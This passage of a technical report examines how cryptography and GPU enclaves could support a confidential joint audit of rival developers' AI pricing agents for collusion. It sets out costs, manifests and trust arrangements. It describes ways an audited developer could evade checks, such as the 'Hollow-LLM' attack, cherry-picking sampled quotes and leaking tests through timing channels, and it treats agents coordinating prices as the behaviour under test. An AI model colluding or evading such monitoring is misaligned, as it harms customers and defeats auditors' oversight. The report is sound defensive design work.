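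*Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for homomorphic encryption, in which the server applies its own unencrypted weights to an encrypted prompt. The market's broker could use this arrangement to encrypt each request for B, decrypt B's quote and encrypt it again for C. Every developer would keep its weights on its own servers, and none could read the test. But the auditor would have to assume that B ran the agreed model, because the encryption doesn't verify which model was used.

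Encrypted numbers also need much more space. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), one encrypted block of 32,768 numbers can take up about 29 megabytes, compared with 66 kilobytes for the same numbers unencrypted at ordinary 16-bit precision.

The best results use Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. THEMIS, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), passed a 128-token input through all 32 of the model's layers on one H100 GPU, which is enough to choose one new token. It was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier system that took 1,651.9 seconds, so it took about 366 seconds.

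*MOAI* (2026) gives timings for a one-token input that add up to about 24 seconds a layer, or 13 minutes for the whole model. Multiplying by the weights takes about three-quarters of that time, so the rule that non-linear steps take the most time doesn't hold for every system.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be that B's model produced a certain quote when given a certain prompt.

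Proof systems depend on random checks that are much cheaper than repeating the work. Suppose B claims to have multiplied two tables correctly:

```
| 1  2 |   | 5  6 |   | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | × | 7  8 | = | 43  50 |
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies both sides by the pair. The right side gives (104, 236). On the left, multiplying the second table by (2, 3) gives (28, 38), and multiplying the first table by that result gives (104, 236), so the claim passes. If B had written 51 instead of 50, the right side would have given (104, 239) and the claim would have failed. For tables with thousands of rows, this check takes a small fraction of the computation needed to multiply the tables again.

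To keep its weights secret, developer B publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It also masks its answers to the verifier's checks with random numbers. If B derives the verifier's random choices from a hash of its own earlier messages, anyone can check the proof later. The proof is sound even if B tries to cheat. But B still sees the test, as it would through an ordinary interface.

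Cryptographic proofs of inference now work for very large models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that the model produced a given reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve handled Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. The reported overhead is 70 to 95 times ordinary inference (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

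By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. In the market, a seller whose replies are randomly sampled could therefore generate several quotes and submit the one that looked most competitive.

Solberg's own system, Sable, closes that gap by covering every token of a reply and fixing the random choices with a number the verifier helps set. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as inference. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

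FlashProve and Sable both prove inference on a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary inference can give slightly different results on different hardware. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The differences could easily change a price, so a developer would need to use the whole-number version both in the audit and with customers.

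*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by checking randomly chosen pieces of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, a proof took about 103 times as long as inference. Song hasn't finished the argument that this version reveals nothing. To limit the extra computation, Song suggests proving about 1 percent of replies.

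Song also describes the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which a provider commits to a seemingly large model whose weights make most of the computation trivial. A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced a reply, but not that the provider sells customers the same model.

### The cost of one market run

The market's three agents write about 600 replies in 200 rounds. At about 33 tokens each, that comes to about 20,000 tokens. The table's last column counts only those tokens, which makes every method look better than it is, because the agents also have to read instructions and earlier prices.

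| Method | Model | Hardware | Reported cost | Assumes participants follow the protocol? | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | One L40S GPU | 202 tokens per second | Yes | 99 seconds |
| Multi-party computation (BumbleBee) | LLaMA-7B | CPUs | About 8 minutes per token | Yes | 111 days |
| Multi-party computation (*FuseFSS*) | BERT-large | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 3.0 seconds, 2.4 GB sent and 37 GB of keys per 128 tokens read | Yes | Can't write text |
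| Multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption (Das and colleagues) | 70 billion weights | Projection | Minutes to hours and gigabytes moved per token; terabytes sent for set-up | Usually | Weeks to years |
| Homomorphic encryption (THEMIS) | Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | About 366 seconds per new token | Yes | 85 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 GPU | 111 tokens per second; 18.8 MB per proof | No | 3 minutes to 2 days |
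| Proof that doesn't hide the weights (Sable) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds and 141 MB per 4,096 tokens | No | 7.5 minutes |
| Spot-check proof (FlashProve-Next) | Qwen3-0.6B | One RTX 6000D GPU | 570 seconds and 8 MB per proof | No | About 3 hours, at 103 times the ordinary run |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Das and colleagues found that just one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their review had been tested under matching conditions.

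Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption are impractical for the market. Even the five-minute system would take 70 days for one run. Extra machines would barely shorten the run, since each token depends on the previous one and each round on the last. The full audit requires 7,830 runs. The models in the table are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Proofs are feasible because the market can run at normal speed and the developers can prepare the proofs afterwards, on as many machines as they like. At Sable's speed, one GPU would take about 41 days to prove every token of the full audit, at a cost of roughly $2,450. But the audit would require about 12,700 proofs per developer, around two-thirds of the number that would expose a closed model.

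FlashProve hides the weights, but the proving time depends on what the auditor wants checked. Its speed was measured on blocks of 1,024 tokens. Proving all 20,000 tokens takes three minutes if they fit into about 20 full blocks, or about an hour and a half if each of the 600 replies needs its own block. Applying the default one-token check to every token would require 20,000 blocks and take about two days.

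The auditor doesn't need to check everything, though. Suppose the developers commit to all their replies before the auditor randomly picks k of them for proof. If a developer used the wrong model for a fraction s of its replies, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If a developer used the wrong model for one reply in ten, an auditor who checked 44 replies would have a 99 percent chance of catching it. If the developer did so for only one reply in a hundred, the auditor would need to check 459 replies to have the same chance.

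### Smaller jobs that cryptography can do now

The step that requires the least computation is for each developer to publish a hash of its weights before the first run. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a 64-gigabyte model takes about a minute. If a court later obtains the weights, it can use the hash to detect whether the developer handed over a different set, but the hash doesn't show which model wrote the replies. A commitment that can be used inside a cryptographic proof takes longer to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on models of up to 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 32-billion-weight model would take a little over an hour.

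A developer can also commit to the calculation behind each reply and open parts of it only if the auditor asks. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), this added 0.97 percent to the inference time of a model with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a similar check on Llama-2-7B in which committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof using an older system. But each opened part includes some of the model's weights, so a developer of a closed model would want to limit how many parts the auditor could request.

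Proving that the auditor calculated a score correctly should be much easier than proving that a model's inference was run correctly. In the market, the score might be the average price over the last 50 rounds, which the auditor compares with a secret limit. The auditor could commit to the limit before the first run and later prove that each verdict followed from it, without revealing the limit.

Some scores have to come from a model, such as a classifier that looks for signs of price-fixing in an agent's hidden reasoning. B doesn't want to show the reasoning, and the auditor doesn't want to show the classifier. Multi-party computation could keep both private, and with a classifier the size of BERT-large it could score a 128-token passage in about three seconds. Scoring 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about eight minutes but would need about 5.8 terabytes of keys, so scoring selected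 passages would be better. B should commit to its reasoning before learning which passages the auditor wants, because otherwise it could edit them first.

The auditor might also want to prove that its classifier gave a certain verdict. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof covering 16 tokens took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads for GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million weights. That is acceptable for a few disputed passages, and a GPU system such as Sable should be much faster.

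Cryptography can also be combined with an enclave. In a method called Slalom, the enclave adds a random mask to each secret number before sending it to an ordinary GPU for multiplication. If the weight is 3, the secret input is 5 and the mask is 40, the GPU calculates 3 × (5 + 40) = 135. The enclave then subtracts 3 × 40 = 120, which it calculated beforehand, to get 3 × 5 = 15. Slalom can also catch wrong answers from the GPU with the same kind of random check as in the table example.

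*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of random noise that lets the model keep its normal number format. On models with 3 and 4 billion weights, it was nearly twice as fast as running everything in an enclave on the main processor. The noise is necessary because an attacker who saw the numbers without it could reconstruct prompts with about 80 percent accuracy.

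Neither system hides the weights from whoever controls the GPU. They would therefore suit an audit in which B's weights stay on B's own GPUs and the auditor's test stays in an enclave beside them. TwinShield is meant to hide the weights too, partly by shuffling numbers, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider the shuffling vulnerable to algebraic attacks. Since GPU enclaves now run only a few percent slower than ordinary GPUs, splitting the work makes most sense when the parties trust the main processor's enclave but not the GPU's.

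## Connecting several developers' models in one protected test

Each double-blind pilot put one model and one test into a single enclave, but in the purchasing market, three models must exchange quotes through the auditor's market program. Research groups have built many of the parts this requires.

Engineers could arrange the enclaves (in square brackets) in three ways:

```
One shared enclave      One enclave per          One enclave at each
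at a neutral host       developer, all at        developer's site, joined
                        a neutral host           by a neutral broker

[ A  B  C  market ]     [A]    [B]    [C]        A's site  B's site  C's site
                           \    |    /             [A]       [B]       [C]
                            [market]                  \       |       /

[market] at broker
```

### One shared enclave

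A standard enclave blocks access from outside but doesn't isolate the programs inside it from each other. If B's inference code ran in the same enclave as C's weights, it might be able to read them. A shared enclave therefore needs a second layer of isolation, between the programs inside it.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many mutually distrustful agents in one AMD enclave with an H100 GPU. AMD's processors can divide an enclave into privilege levels. Omega reserves the top level for a small monitor and the next for the software that manages the agents. Agents and models run below these levels and can't read the memory of either. Agents have no network access of their own, so they send each message through the managing software, which checks it against a policy before passing it on. Agents can query a model but can't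 read its weights.

Bodea and colleagues wanted Omega to save resources as well as keep secrets. Giving each agent its own enclave adds about 18 seconds of start-up time, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 enclaves on one machine. Messages also travelled more than ten times as fast within Omega's shared enclave as between separate ones. These savings matter to a cloud company with thousands of short-lived agents, but they matter little to the market, where an 18-second start would add less than half a percent to a 67-minute run.

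The risk is much larger than the saving. If B's code got past the inner isolation, it could reach both rivals' weights and the auditor's test. Omega also doesn't defend against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a program's secrets from clues such as its timing or memory use. These attacks are hard to rule out when competitors run code on the same processor.

### One enclave per developer

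With separate enclaves, the hardware encrypts each developer's memory under a different key. A hostile B would control only its own enclave and see only the messages that the market program sent to it. To reach C's weights, B would have to defeat the hardware or find a flaw in C's software.

The auditor's test is less safe, because B's enclave has to decrypt each request. Unless something restricted where the enclave could send data, the auditor would have to trust B's code not to pass the requests on, much as AVERI had to trust Google's closed code in the Gemini pilot.

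### An enclave at each developer's site

This layout resembles the test through developers' interfaces, except that the broker can check which model is answering before it sends any prompts. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) describes a way to make this check while opening the connection. When a program contacts the broker, the two exchange attestation evidence during the TLS handshake, which sets up an ordinary secure web connection. The method works across different types of enclave.

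The protected links don't have to slow the test much. In *Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) connected enclaves in separately run networks and found that distributed workloads ran 6.1 percent slower than without encryption. Their system set up a cluster of 100 machines in under 1.5 seconds, and the market needs only a handful of machines.

B's weights would never leave its premises, which is probably the easiest arrangement for its lawyers to accept. But B, one of the companies under test, would own the machine that decrypts the auditor's requests, so it would be in a position to tamper with the hardware. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) notes that two recent physical attacks on enclaves require the machine's owner to be malicious, because taking over its software isn't enough.

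| | One shared enclave | One enclave per developer at a neutral host | One enclave at each developer's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a hostile developer could reach | Everyone's secrets, if its code got past the inner isolation | Requests and prices sent to its own agent, if its code could leak them | The same, with physical access to the machine that decrypts them |
| What a physical attack by the host could reach | Everyone's secrets | Everyone's secrets, though in separate enclaves | The test, but no developer's weights |
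| Who can stop the test | The host, or a developer that withholds its model | The host, or a developer whose agent stops replying | The broker's host, or any developer that switches off its machine |
| How B updates its model | All parties start again with a new enclave | B's enclave restarts and the parties check the group again | B restarts its own enclave and the broker checks the new hash |

The systems in this section don't guarantee that a test will finish. B might want to stop a test it expected to go badly, even though it couldn't see the quotes. The parties could agree beforehand to publicly report any unexplained interruption.

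Updating a model halfway through a session would also mix two versions of it in one result. Whatever the layout, the parties should either finish the session with the old version or start a new session with the updated one.

The site layout seems best for a first joint audit whose test the auditor plans to retire, because no developer has to hand over its weights. Separate enclaves at a neutral host make more sense when the auditor wants to reuse the test or the prompts are dangerous. A single shared enclave is hard to justify for direct competitors, since they would gain little from the faster messages.

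### What engineers have built and measured

Thijsman and colleagues designed their system, 2cVM, for a shared enclave. The parties first negotiate a Commitment Manifest, a file that lists the parties, their programs, the data each program may read and the outputs each party may collect. One party sends it to the enclave, which rejects any other manifest until a full reset. The enclave signs the manifest with a key that its attestation report authenticates, so each party can confirm that the agreed rules are in force before it uploads anything.

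The enclave quarantines each uploaded program while checking that it requests only the permissions in the manifest. Once the last upload arrives, the enclave joins the programs and runs them in WebAssembly, a sandboxed format that keeps each program's memory separate.

Thijsman and colleagues tested 2cVM on one AMD server without a GPU. Multiplying a matrix by a vector took 6.2 percent longer than without protection, while looking up database records in scattered order took about twice as long. In the only AI test, a small model took 2.75 seconds to classify an image of a handwritten digit 5,000 times, compared with 2.40 seconds unprotected, or 1.28 seconds with arithmetic shortcuts that WebAssembly doesn't allow. The processor produces attestation reports one at a time, at about 4.4 milliseconds each, so four parties would wait less than 20 milliseconds.

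The prototype doesn't encrypt its network links or verify who is uploading a program. The manifest controls which outputs exist but not what they contain, so B's code can hide part of the test in any result it has permission to produce. Moving a commercial model's inference software into WebAssembly could also take more work than the rewriting that Google judged too much for its pilot.

In *Sharing is caring*, Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) assume that the parties can't fully check one another's code. Their system, MICA, gives each component its own enclave on a shared machine and restricts the channels between them. Each enclave submits a policy listing the memory it will share with other enclaves or with the host. If the policy is compatible with the others', the firmware enforces it and nobody can change it afterwards.

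A policy can also set conditions on the other enclaves' channels. The auditor could require B's enclave to have exactly one link, to the market program. B's inference code would then have no direct channel for sending the test to B. This would fix the main weakness of the Gemini pilot without anyone having to read the developer's code.

MICA can also produce a single signed report on the whole group, covering each enclave's software and policy and the active links between them. Four separate reports would show that each enclave was genuine but not how they were connected.

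Processors with the Arm features that MICA needs aren't widely available, so Al Sadi and colleagues measured MICA's speed on a small development board that imitates them. Enclaves took 2 to 4 percent longer to start, and each policy took about 1.5 seconds to upload and check. A group report took 246 milliseconds for two enclaves and 598 for three. With MICA, messages arrived 2.5 to 14.5 times as fast as encrypted messages sent through memory that the host could see.

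In a separate demonstration, Al Sadi and colleagues put an agent, a language model and a network gateway in three enclaves, and only the gateway could reach the outside. The market would be set up similarly, but with three developers' models instead of one. MICA doesn't block timing channels, so B's program could still signal to an accomplice at the host by varying how long it took to reply.

*Cove*, a 2026 framework, is meant to save auditors from designing a new protocol for every audit. It joins attested computations into workflows with several stages and parties. In the market, for example, one stage could certify the hash of B's weights and the next could reject any other model. Cove's three example workflows are inference from a model with attested capabilities, a confidential benchmark, and a two-sided capability check.

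Cove's developers ran the full benchmark workflow on Intel enclaves. They used dstack, open-source software that runs ordinary applications in enclaves and also supports NVIDIA's GPU enclaves. The run showed that the workflow was feasible, but a benchmark doesn't require models to respond to each other.

None of these evaluations tested rival frontier models together. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of enclaves for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) found no broadly established framework that connects the available parts from end to end. They also list attestation across chains of agents as an open problem. If A's enclave checks the market program and the market program checks B's enclave, A has no direct evidence about B. The market can avoid this problem because the parties know every enclave in advance and can check them all. Avoiding it would be harder if B's agent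 could hire other agents during the test.

### The market in separate enclaves

If the developers choose separate enclaves at a neutral host, the basic line-up needs four, one for each of the three agents and one for the auditor's market program. If both sellers use B's model, B needs two enclaves, because two copies in the same enclave might share information outside the market.

The parties begin by agreeing on a manifest, which might look like this:

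```
PARTIES    Developers A, B and C; the auditor
ENCLAVES   Agents:  hashes of runtime, weights, prompt and harness
           Market:  hashes of market program and secret test file
LINKS      Each agent <-> market; no others
RUNS       7,830, each starting with empty memory
OUTPUTS    Share of coordinated runs in each line-up,
           sent to all four parties
CHANGES    None; any change ends the session
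```

All four parties sign it. The hash of the test file commits the auditor to one test. A system prompt may be short enough for a rival to guess and then confirm by comparing hashes, so B should add a long random number to its prompt before hashing it.

Next, each of the four parties requests an attestation report from all four enclaves, using its own nonce, for 16 checks in total. Each party compares the hashes with the manifest and confirms that the enclaves have only the agreed links. The market enclave and each agent's enclave also check each other as they connect.

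The parties release their keys and the test only if every check passes. B then sends its enclave the key to the encrypted weights on the host's disks, and the auditor sends the encrypted test to the market enclave.

B should make sure that only its inference program can receive the key. Some enclaves, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole operating system. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, widely used software for managing groups of servers, can open a command line inside one. In their system, a key service checks the application as well as the enclave and the GPU before releasing a key, and the operating system can't copy out the application's memory.

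The rounds follow the same order as in the interface test, but the market program, instead of the broker, passes on the messages and alters prices. The developers' staff see none of this. The host can still observe the length and timing of the encrypted messages, so the market program should pad every message to the same length.

After each run, the program compares the average price with the auditor's secret limit. It could also check whether B's and C's system prompts both require a 30 percent markup, which the price record doesn't show. With both sellers' permission, their enclaves would send the prompts to the market enclave, and the program would report only yes or no, so neither seller would have to show its prompt to the other. The manifest would have to list this answer as an extra output, since even one yes or no reveals something about the prompts.

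At the end, the market enclave signs the scores together with the manifest's hash. Nobody can take back the scores once they are released. Each enclave erases the keys it received and shuts down. The host still has the encrypted weights but can't read them, provided B never releases the key to another enclave.

The table shows who can see each item if the enclaves work as intended:

| Item | B's staff | A's and C's staff | Auditor's staff | Host's staff | Where it is readable |
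|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the parties share it | Anywhere |
| B's weights and private code | Yes | No | No | No | B's enclave |
| B's system prompt | Yes | No | No | No | B's enclave, and the market enclave if B agrees |
| B's hidden reasoning | No | No | No | No | B's enclave |
| Instructions and costs sent to B's agent | No | No | Yes | No | B's enclave and the market enclave |
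| Price limit and planned alterations | No | No | Yes | No | Market enclave |
| True quotes | No | No | No | No | Market enclave, and the enclave of the agent that made each quote |
| Length and timing of messages | No | No | No | Yes | The host's network |
| Final scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | If published | Anywhere |

The auditor's staff can't read the quotes under this manifest. If B and C coordinated in an unexpected way, the auditor would see a high score but couldn't read the transcript to find out why. The auditor might therefore want to negotiate access to some transcripts.

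### Who reviews whose code

In Trask and colleagues' two-party design behind the Gemini pilot, each side approves the other's code, which takes two reviews. If every party reviews every other party's code, n parties need n(n − 1) reviews. Three developers and one auditor would therefore need 4 × 3 = 12 reviews, and in six of them a developer would read a competitor's code.

These six matter most in a shared enclave, where B's code runs beside C's weights. With separate enclaves, the auditor could review each developer's code and each developer could review the market program, which takes 2(n − 1) = 6 reviews. C would then rely on the auditor to notice if B's code could leak C's quotes. With MICA's restrictions, the auditor wouldn't have to check the developers' code for leaks either. Only the three reviews of the market program would remain, but all parties would have to trust the firmware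 that enforces the restrictions.

Developers can also reduce the review work by running their models on the same public inference program and supplying their weights and settings as data. dstack's documentation shows how to run vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, inside an enclave. If this shared runtime also includes the market program, each party needs to review only one program, for a total of n reviews.

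The parties would then have to trust the people who maintain the runtime, and one overlooked flaw could expose every model. A developer whose model relies on proprietary components would also have to rebuild them, as Google would have had to for Gemini. The rebuilt model might set slightly different prices from the commercial one.

The parties could instead hire one reviewer to read everyone's code, which also takes n reviews. No developer would have to show its code to a competitor, but the reviewer would see the private methods of all three, and the parties would have to trust the reviewer to be honest and competent. A second reviewer could confirm the hashes by repeating the builds, but might disagree with the first about whether the code is safe.

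| Arrangement | Reviews for n parties | One developer and an auditor | Three developers and an auditor | Five developers and an auditor | Trust added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reviews everyone | n(n − 1) | 2 | 12 | 30 | None |
| Auditor and developers review each other | 2(n − 1) | 2 | 6 | 10 | The auditor's judgement of rivals' code |
| One delegated reviewer | n | 2 | 4 | 6 | The reviewer's honesty, competence and discretion |
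| Everyone reviews one shared runtime | n | 2 | 4 | 6 | The runtime's maintainers |
| Restricted links; developers review only the market program | n − 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | The firmware that restricts the links |

The differences grow if the audit becomes a regular service, because changes to inference code need review, though new weights alone do not. If each of the three developers changes its inference code once a month and the other three parties review every change, they would do 108 reviews a year in total, while a single delegated reviewer would do 36.

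A regular service also needs a rule for approving changes. dstack lets its users set such rules in advance, for example by requiring several parties to approve an update. The rules can be kept in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect (*Dstack*, 2025). Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a service for combining several organisations' data, also lets participants change the rules by vote. Thijsman and colleagues object that once a party has handed over its data, it can't be sure how such a system will behave. A sensible compromise would be to allow votes between sessions and lock the manifest during each session.

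*Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends voting to the machines themselves. A committee of enclaves from different chip makers must approve each machine that joins or leaves. A committee of 3t + 1 machines can tolerate an attacker controlling t of them, so a committee of four could tolerate one. The system also splits stored secrets into shares, so a flaw in one maker's chips wouldn't expose them. A joint audit could protect its decryption keys this way, but running the models on shares would bring back the overhead of multi-party computation.

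If new software needed approval from only three of the four parties, then A, C and the auditor might accept a program that B considers unsafe. They still couldn't expose B's weights, because B could refuse to release its key, but they could run the test without B.

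## Running frontier-size models in enclaves and what it costs

Giving each developer its own enclave works only if its model fits inside. A model with one trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, at one byte per weight. The single H100 in the Gemini pilot had 80 gigabytes. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated that the largest models had hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, so an audit of the strongest models would have to split each one across several GPUs.

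Ordinary processors can have enough memory for frontier-size models, but they are too slow. The 2025 prototype on Amazon's processors ran a model with 8 billion weights at about two tokens per second, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that processor enclaves can't read memory fast enough for models with 70 billion weights.

GPUs also need spare memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The table shows how much memory a trillion-weight model would leave for the cache. The B200 figure is the usable memory researchers measured, and the B300 figure uses the 288 gigabytes per GPU given in Supermicro's *Secure AI*.

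| Hardware | Total GPU memory | Space left after 1,000 GB of weights | Encrypts links between GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, as in the pilot | 80 GB | Doesn't fit | No links |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | Doesn't fit | No |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 128 GB | No |
| Eight B200s | 1,464 GB | 464 GB | Yes |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 1,304 GB | Yes |

### What needs protection when a model is split

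Every link between the processors running a model needs encryption. The GPUs in a server constantly exchange activations, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. The SpliTEE experiments showed that an eavesdropper could use these activations to reconstruct much of a prompt. Prompts, replies and commands travel between the main processor and the GPUs over a slower link called PCIe. If a model is too large for one server, activations also travel across a network.

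A data centre's scheduling software, such as Kubernetes, decides which machine runs each enclave. This software can run outside the enclaves because it handles only encrypted files, although it could still delay or stop a test. The inference program has its own scheduler, which collects requests from many markets and sends them to the GPUs in batches. This scheduler handles the decrypted requests, so it has to run inside the enclave, and someone has to check that it doesn't mix text from different runs.

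Encryption hides what the GPUs send but not when they send it or how much. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that the full protected mode disables performance counters because they could reveal what a GPU is doing. The mode also restricts the GPU's usual timers. Inference programs normally time several versions of a calculation and choose the fastest, so without reliable timers they can choose a slower one.

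### What NVIDIA's chips support

A GPU enclave can now use more than one GPU. The belief that it can use only one may come from an early-access release that supported only a single GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Platform Support* page.

Eight NVIDIA Hopper GPUs (H100 or H200) can run together in one enclave. This mode, called Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, unencrypted. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply confirms that a physical attacker could read the NVLink traffic, but would need hard-to-obtain equipment and would probably have to modify the circuit board. The reply calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". Rival developers might reject that trade-off in a joint audit because the host physically controls the machines.

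The newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, encrypt NVLink in hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur described Blackwell enclaves with up to eight GPUs in August 2025, but working software took longer. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user couldn't get NVLink to appear in an eight-GPU enclave and later confirmed that a new driver had fixed the problem. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists multi-GPU support for the B200 in the first general release, from May 2026, and its *Release Notes* list the same support for the B300 in the next version.

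The release notes also require all the GPUs in a multi-GPU server to belong to one enclave, so developers A and B can't split a server. The market's three agents would need three servers with 24 GPUs in total, even if one of the models could run on four GPUs. The auditor's market program could run in an enclave on an ordinary processor.

Models that need more than eight GPUs are harder to protect. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that protected GPUs in different servers can't exchange data directly over the network. The data has to pass through each server's main processor, over an encrypted path that carries only about 10 gigabytes per second. The researchers did not measure how much this would slow a model.

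NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 may avoid the problem for many models by connecting 72 GPUs in one rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes it as the first system to extend NVIDIA's enclave protection across a whole rack, and NVIDIA says the system is in full production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims speeds close to those of unencrypted systems, but an auditor should wait for measurements before relying on that claim.

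### How much speed the protection costs

The slowdown depends more on the software and the length of the replies than on the model's size. Rows in the table without a named source come from the B200 benchmark. Employees of Confidential.ai wrote it, and the company presumably has a commercial interest in the technology.

| Model | GPUs | Test conditions | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Schambach and colleagues) | One H200 | 1 to 64 requests at a time | 63% to 35% |
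| Qwen3-8B | One B200 | Standard software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One B200 | Modified software | Typically 1.2%, at worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Four B200s | 1,024 tokens read, 2,048 written | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | 1,024 read, 2,048 written | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | 1,024 read, 256 written | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Eight B200s | About 4,000 read, 256 written | 11.1% |
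| Qwen3.5-397B | Eight B200s | About 32,000 read, 256 written | 1.9% |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed. Its own results for Qwen3.5-397B on B300s show losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

Small models can slow down the most because part of the delay is fixed. In one B200 test, the processor sent the GPU about 185 commands for each step of generation, and encryption added about 12 microseconds to each command. That comes to 2.2 milliseconds a step, close to the measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds, when an unprotected step took only 4.51 milliseconds. A program can remove most of this delay by recording a whole step's commands in advance and sending them as one.

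With standard software, a protected GPU also has to wait after each token for the processor to finish copying it, whereas an unprotected GPU can start the next step during the copy. Moving the copying to a separate worker removes most of this wait. PipeLLM, one of the systems covered in *LLMs in Cloud*, instead predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance.

Encrypting the NVLink connections between GPUs reduces their capacity by roughly 10 to 18 percent, which matters most while the GPUs process a prompt. A long reply spreads this delay over many tokens, but the market's replies average only about 33 tokens. An auditor should therefore expect a larger slowdown than the 1.5 to 3 percent measured with 2,048-token replies, unless the agents reason at length before they quote.

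Before setting a timetable, the auditor should also test how many markets each server can handle. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that enclave protection can make a larger model reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

### When the developers use different chips

All these measurements come from NVIDIA chips, but developers also run models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. If C's model runs on TPUs, C could move it to NVIDIA GPUs for the audit, or the parties could connect two types of enclave.

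Moving the model puts all three agents under the same protection, and each party needs to understand only one kind of attestation. The Gemini pilot showed that Google could run at least one small model on an H100, but a larger one would probably need more engineering.

The move could also change C's prices, because a small difference in rounding between chips can occasionally change a token and then everything that follows it. The auditor could check for this by comparing 63 runs on each type of chip, as it would to detect a change of model during the test, but small shifts in price could still go unnoticed.

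If different enclaves are connected, C's model can stay on its usual hardware. The agents exchange only short messages, so they don't need matching chips or a fast link. But each party has to verify another chipmaker's attestation, and C's chip has to offer suitable protection.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect an AI chip. Some chips have their own enclave and can receive encrypted data. Others must be attached to an enclave on the main processor, which sends them unencrypted data. The companies warn that the second approach "is not airtight", even if the hardware blocks other programs from using the chip.

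If C is Google, its rivals would also have to trust Google's attestation of its own chips, much as the pilot's evaluators had to trust Google's cloud. Moving to NVIDIA GPUs would then be better, provided the model's prices stayed the same. If C were independent of the chip's maker and the chip had its own enclave, connecting the two systems would probably be easier and would test something closer to the commercial product.

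### What is available now

*Beyond Training* reported in September 2026 that none of four vendors' interfaces offered enclave inference, but it relied on documents from 22 May. It attributes the gap to the vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology.

*OTRO* (2026) reported in June that Meta, Microsoft and Google were already assembling production systems for confidential inference. This report doesn't establish that an outside auditor can use those systems, or that they protect a developer's weights from the machine's operator.

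A joint audit at a neutral host can go ahead without changes to the commercial interfaces. NVIDIA has published a design in which a developer sends an encrypted model to a customer's machines and keeps control of the weights and source code. The customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what the system may log. An audit host could use a similar arrangement in which the rules come from the parties' manifest rather than from a single customer.

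### The computing bill for the market

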